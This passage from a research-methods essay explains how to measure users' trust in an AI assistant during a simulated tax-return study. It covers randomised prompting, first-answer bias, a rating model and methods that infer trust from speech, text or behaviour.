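On a scale from 0 to 4, first answers differed from later ones by only −0.06 to +0.07 points, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07. Scores adjusted for all the possible biases also correlated above 0.99 with the raw scores, but this is weaker evidence than the direct estimates. For most items, only about one answer in 20 was a first answer, so the correlation would still have been about 0.998 if every first answer had been 0.3 standard deviations too high.

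The study couldn't show whether starting the diary affected all the women's answers, because everyone began on the first day and nobody went without a diary. Arslan and colleagues suggest also randomising the start date and the frequency of questions. The tax study randomises both. About 23 per cent of people in the prompted groups reach the 10th turn without seeing a prompt (0.85⁹ = 0.23), and researchers can compare these people's first answers with those of people who have answered before.

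Planned missingness makes it harder to study how one answer relates to the next. Arslan and colleagues calculate that they could have used only about 3 per cent of days to test whether mood affects risk-taking a day later, because they would have needed three particular answers on two consecutive days. If the tax researchers want to know whether a low stated probability on one turn predicts low trust on the next, they will have both answers for only about 1 per cent of pairs of neighbouring ordinary turns (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.5).

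### Which comparison reveals which effect

| Comparison | What it reveals |
| --- | --- |
| Main and error-free groups, after the 10th and 20th turns | How the errors changed ratings, apart from tiredness and drift that affect both groups |
| People in the same group and at the same turn who have answered different numbers of prompts | How earlier prompts changed ratings |
| Main and unprompted groups, answers looked up and final scores | How prompts changed behaviour and trust |
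| Unprompted and unasked groups, answers looked up | How the opening scale changed behaviour |
| Panel and assistant as the asker | Politeness towards the assistant |

A study needs one group that doesn't answer the trust scale at the start, because words in the scale, such as "sincere", might make people suspicious before the conversation begins. The effect of answering the scale early is easier to see in what people look up than in their final scores. The group that skipped the opening scale answers it for the first time at the end, and first answers can be too high.

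With 150 people per group, the study can detect only fairly large effects of asking. It has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 points between the main and unprompted groups' final scores, or of about 16 percentage points between the shares of each group who look up a particular answer. The experiments on mood suggest that first trust ratings might be about 0.16 points too high. A simple comparison would need about 940 first-time and 940 repeat respondents to detect a bias of that size reliably. A study of ordinary size can therefore rule out a large bias, but it can't estimate a small one precisely enough to correct for it.

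The comparisons in the table can't show whether the invented leaflet changed what the trust question means to people, because only some groups see the leaflet. The probability question is a partial check, because "correct" has a fixed meaning in this task. If people's trust ratings fall after the leaflet but the probabilities they give for later answers being correct don't, they may have become stricter about giving a 6, or they may doubt something other than the assistant's accuracy.

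### A model of the ratings

Researchers can combine these comparisons in a single model:

rating = usual level + change at this turn + effect of earlier prompts + error

or, for person i at turn t,

Yᵢₜ = uᵢ + cₜ + b × nᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here uᵢ is the person's usual rating, and cₜ is the average change by turn t, which the researchers estimate separately for people who see errors and people who don't. nᵢₜ is the number of earlier prompts, b is the effect of each one, and eᵢₜ is everything else. Suppose Marta's usual rating is 5.4, the assistant's first error lowers ratings by 1.2 points on average, and each earlier prompt lowers them by 0.05. If she has already answered three prompts and eᵢₜ is −0.05, her rating is 5.4 − 1.2 − 0.15 − 0.05, or 4.

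The model can separate the effect of the turn (cₜ) from the effect of each earlier prompt (b) only if people at the same turn have answered different numbers of prompts. If researchers prompt everyone after every turn, the number of earlier prompts is always t − 1. Suppose the average rating falls by 0.03 points per turn. Trust might be falling by that amount while the prompts have no effect. Or trust might be rising by 0.02 per turn as people gain experience with the assistant, while each prompt lowers the answer by 0.05. Both explanations predict the same average ratings, so recruiting more people wouldn't help.

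Any fixed schedule, such as a question every ten minutes, has the same problem. Random prompting solves it. Suppose that at the 15th turn, the people in one group who have answered one prompt give an average rating of 5.30, and those who have answered five give 5.10. They have all had 15 turns with the same assistant, so apart from chance, the difference must come from the four extra prompts, which lowered the rating by an average of 0.05 points each.

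This works only if n counts every prompt the software showed, including those people skipped. Users who are losing trust may skip more prompts, so the number they answered is no longer random. The model assumes that every prompt has the same effect, so if the first has a larger effect than the rest, it needs a separate term. The study also records what people look up, because b can't show whether earlier prompts changed their trust or only their answers.

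Marta's own reaction to the error is harder to estimate, because one rating per prompt can't separate it from her slips and passing moods. If her trust fell by 2 points when the average fall was 1.2, the extra 0.8 goes into eᵢₜ along with those slips and moods.

### Sliders and buttons

Marta could use a slider to report a change in trust whenever she noticed one. But if the slider stays at 5 for ten turns, her trust may have been steady, or she may have been too busy with the tax return to move it. The slider may also keep her thinking about trust throughout the conversation, so the study would still need an unprompted group.

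Walker and colleagues list continuous handset controls among the common measures of trust in automated cars, and provide criteria for judging such measures. Researchers could test a slider by hiding it at random moments and asking for a fresh rating. If the new rating usually agrees with the slider's last position, they can be more confident that the slider still reflects participants' trust when nobody has moved it.

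### Inferring trust from what users say

A program that could infer trust from the conversation could measure it without interrupting the user. Li (2023), in *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, tested the idea with 24 people who ran a simulated space station's air-cleaning system with advice from a voice assistant. One version of the assistant was always right, and the other was right 20 per cent of the time. After each of 12 tasks, the assistant asked six open-ended questions, such as how the person would describe its performance, and the person then filled in Jian's scale. Li trained machine-learning models to predict the scale score from the spoken answers.

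The best models that used only the words explained 34 to 37 per cent of the variance in trust scores, and the best model that also used features of the voice explained 71 per cent. The most informative feature was how positive the words were. Only the lower figures apply to text chats, and they are less impressive than they look because the difference in trust between the two versions of the assistant would by itself account for about a quarter of the variance. A program that only detected which version someone had used would do almost as well as the text models.

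The models with voice features did better, explaining most of the variance even when Li analysed each version of the assistant separately. But these figures don't separate differences between people from changes within one person, so a model could do well by identifying people who are generally trusting. The method also still required asking users about the assistant, because the models analysed their answers. Li describes measuring trust in free-flowing conversation as an unsolved problem.

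An earlier study, *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (2020), looked for signs such as slower speech and longer pauses, which people also use with listeners who may not understand them. A program could tell with up to 76 per cent accuracy whether someone was talking to a reliable or an unreliable assistant. However, the program was classifying the assistant's reliability, and two people talking to the same unreliable assistant may trust it to very different degrees.

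Wang, Tulk Jesso and colleagues (2025), in *VizTrust*, present a tool that does work on free-flowing text. After each message from the user, language models rate four kinds of trust from 1 to 7, looking for these cues:

| Belief | Cues in the user's messages |
| --- | --- |
| Competence | Accepts advice, recognises expertise, asks follow-up questions |
| Integrity | Doubts sources, asks for verification, tolerates limitations |
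| Benevolence | Shares personal details or feelings, seeks guidance |
| Predictability | Mentions earlier exchanges that went well |

Many of these cues have other explanations. Marta may ask a follow-up question because the reply was unclear, and she shares personal details because a tax return requires them. She may also never mention earlier exchanges, leaving no basis for a predictability rating.

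An example in the paper shows how one belief can affect the rating of another. A user complains that a chatbot keeps giving generic advice, such as journaling. The model that rates integrity outputs a 3, "somewhat low", with a note that the user hasn't explicitly expressed mistrust in the chatbot's honesty. The complaint is about competence or perhaps benevolence, so the low integrity score seems to come from the user's general frustration.

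Wang and colleagues illustrate the tool with a single case and don't compare its ratings with users' own. Wang told Communications of the ACM that surveys remain valuable, especially for subjective experiences (*AIs Capture Trust Cues*). *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) uses call-centre conversations to test whether a language model gives the same reading when it analyses the same text again, and whether different models agree. A method that fails either test isn't dependable, but passing both doesn't make it valid, because several models could consistently rate politeness as trust.

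### Inferring trust from what users do

Ficke and colleagues also plan to infer trust from behaviour. They count how often participants accept a machine's request for help, check its performance record or tell it to work faster or more carefully. They also time participants' replies and treat faster ones as a sign of lower trust, because a fast reply suggests the person is watching for problems. But someone who trusts a machine might also reply quickly because they assume its requests are important.

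In the tax study, the most useful behaviour to record is which answers people look up. The payment for each correct entry and the effort of checking are the same on every turn, which removes two common reasons why behaviour might change when trust hasn't. People's own knowledge can still affect which answers they look up, so the software should vary the order of the questions but keep the two planted errors in the same places.

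Some systems combine ratings and behaviour into a single estimate of the user's trust. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that takes its initial estimate from a questionnaire, then updates it at each step using a new rating and whether the user adopted the answer. Researchers who want to study whether trust and reliance agree should keep ratings and behaviour separate. If a user gives a high rating but rejects the answer, a combined score may barely move, hiding the disagreement.

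### Checking the alternatives

Researchers usually use questionnaires to check whether methods that don't ask users about their trust still measure it. Li's models learned to predict Jian's scale, and Ficke and colleagues plan to check their behavioural measures against a trust scale and their own short question. A model trained to predict ratings will also reproduce any politeness in them that shows up in people's words. Comparison with ratings can also understate how well a method measures trust. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.80, even a perfect measure of trust would explain only 80 per cent of their variance.

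Researchers could use the tax study to check a text-based method without relying on ratings. They would run the method on the conversations of the unasked group, who said nothing about trust until the end. If the method works, its scores should fall after the planted errors, and people with lower scores should look up more of the next few answers. Researchers would also need an unasked group that saw no errors, to see whether scores fall anyway as conversations go on. These results would show that the method detects something related to errors and reliance. To distinguish trust from irritation, researchers would also need an event that annoys people without giving them a reason to doubt the assistant, such as a slow reply.

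### Reading one user's beliefs at every turn

The study can't show how benevolent Marta thinks the assistant is after each reply. Asking three items for each of the four beliefs would mean 360 questions over 30 turns, and Marta would be unlikely to answer the last hundred carefully. A single benevolence item would take only 30 answers, but her rating would have to move by at least two points before a researcher could distinguish the change from error. Averaging her answers over several turns would reduce the error but make it harder to tell when her belief changed.

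Even comparing group averages would be difficult. If a quarter of the prompts included a benevolence item, about 30 people in the main group and 30 in the error-free group would answer it right after the 10th turn. A difference of less than about 0.9 points between the two groups' averages would probably go undetected.

Better wording or scheduling wouldn't fully solve the problem, because most replies about tax give Marta almost no evidence of whether the assistant has good intentions toward her.
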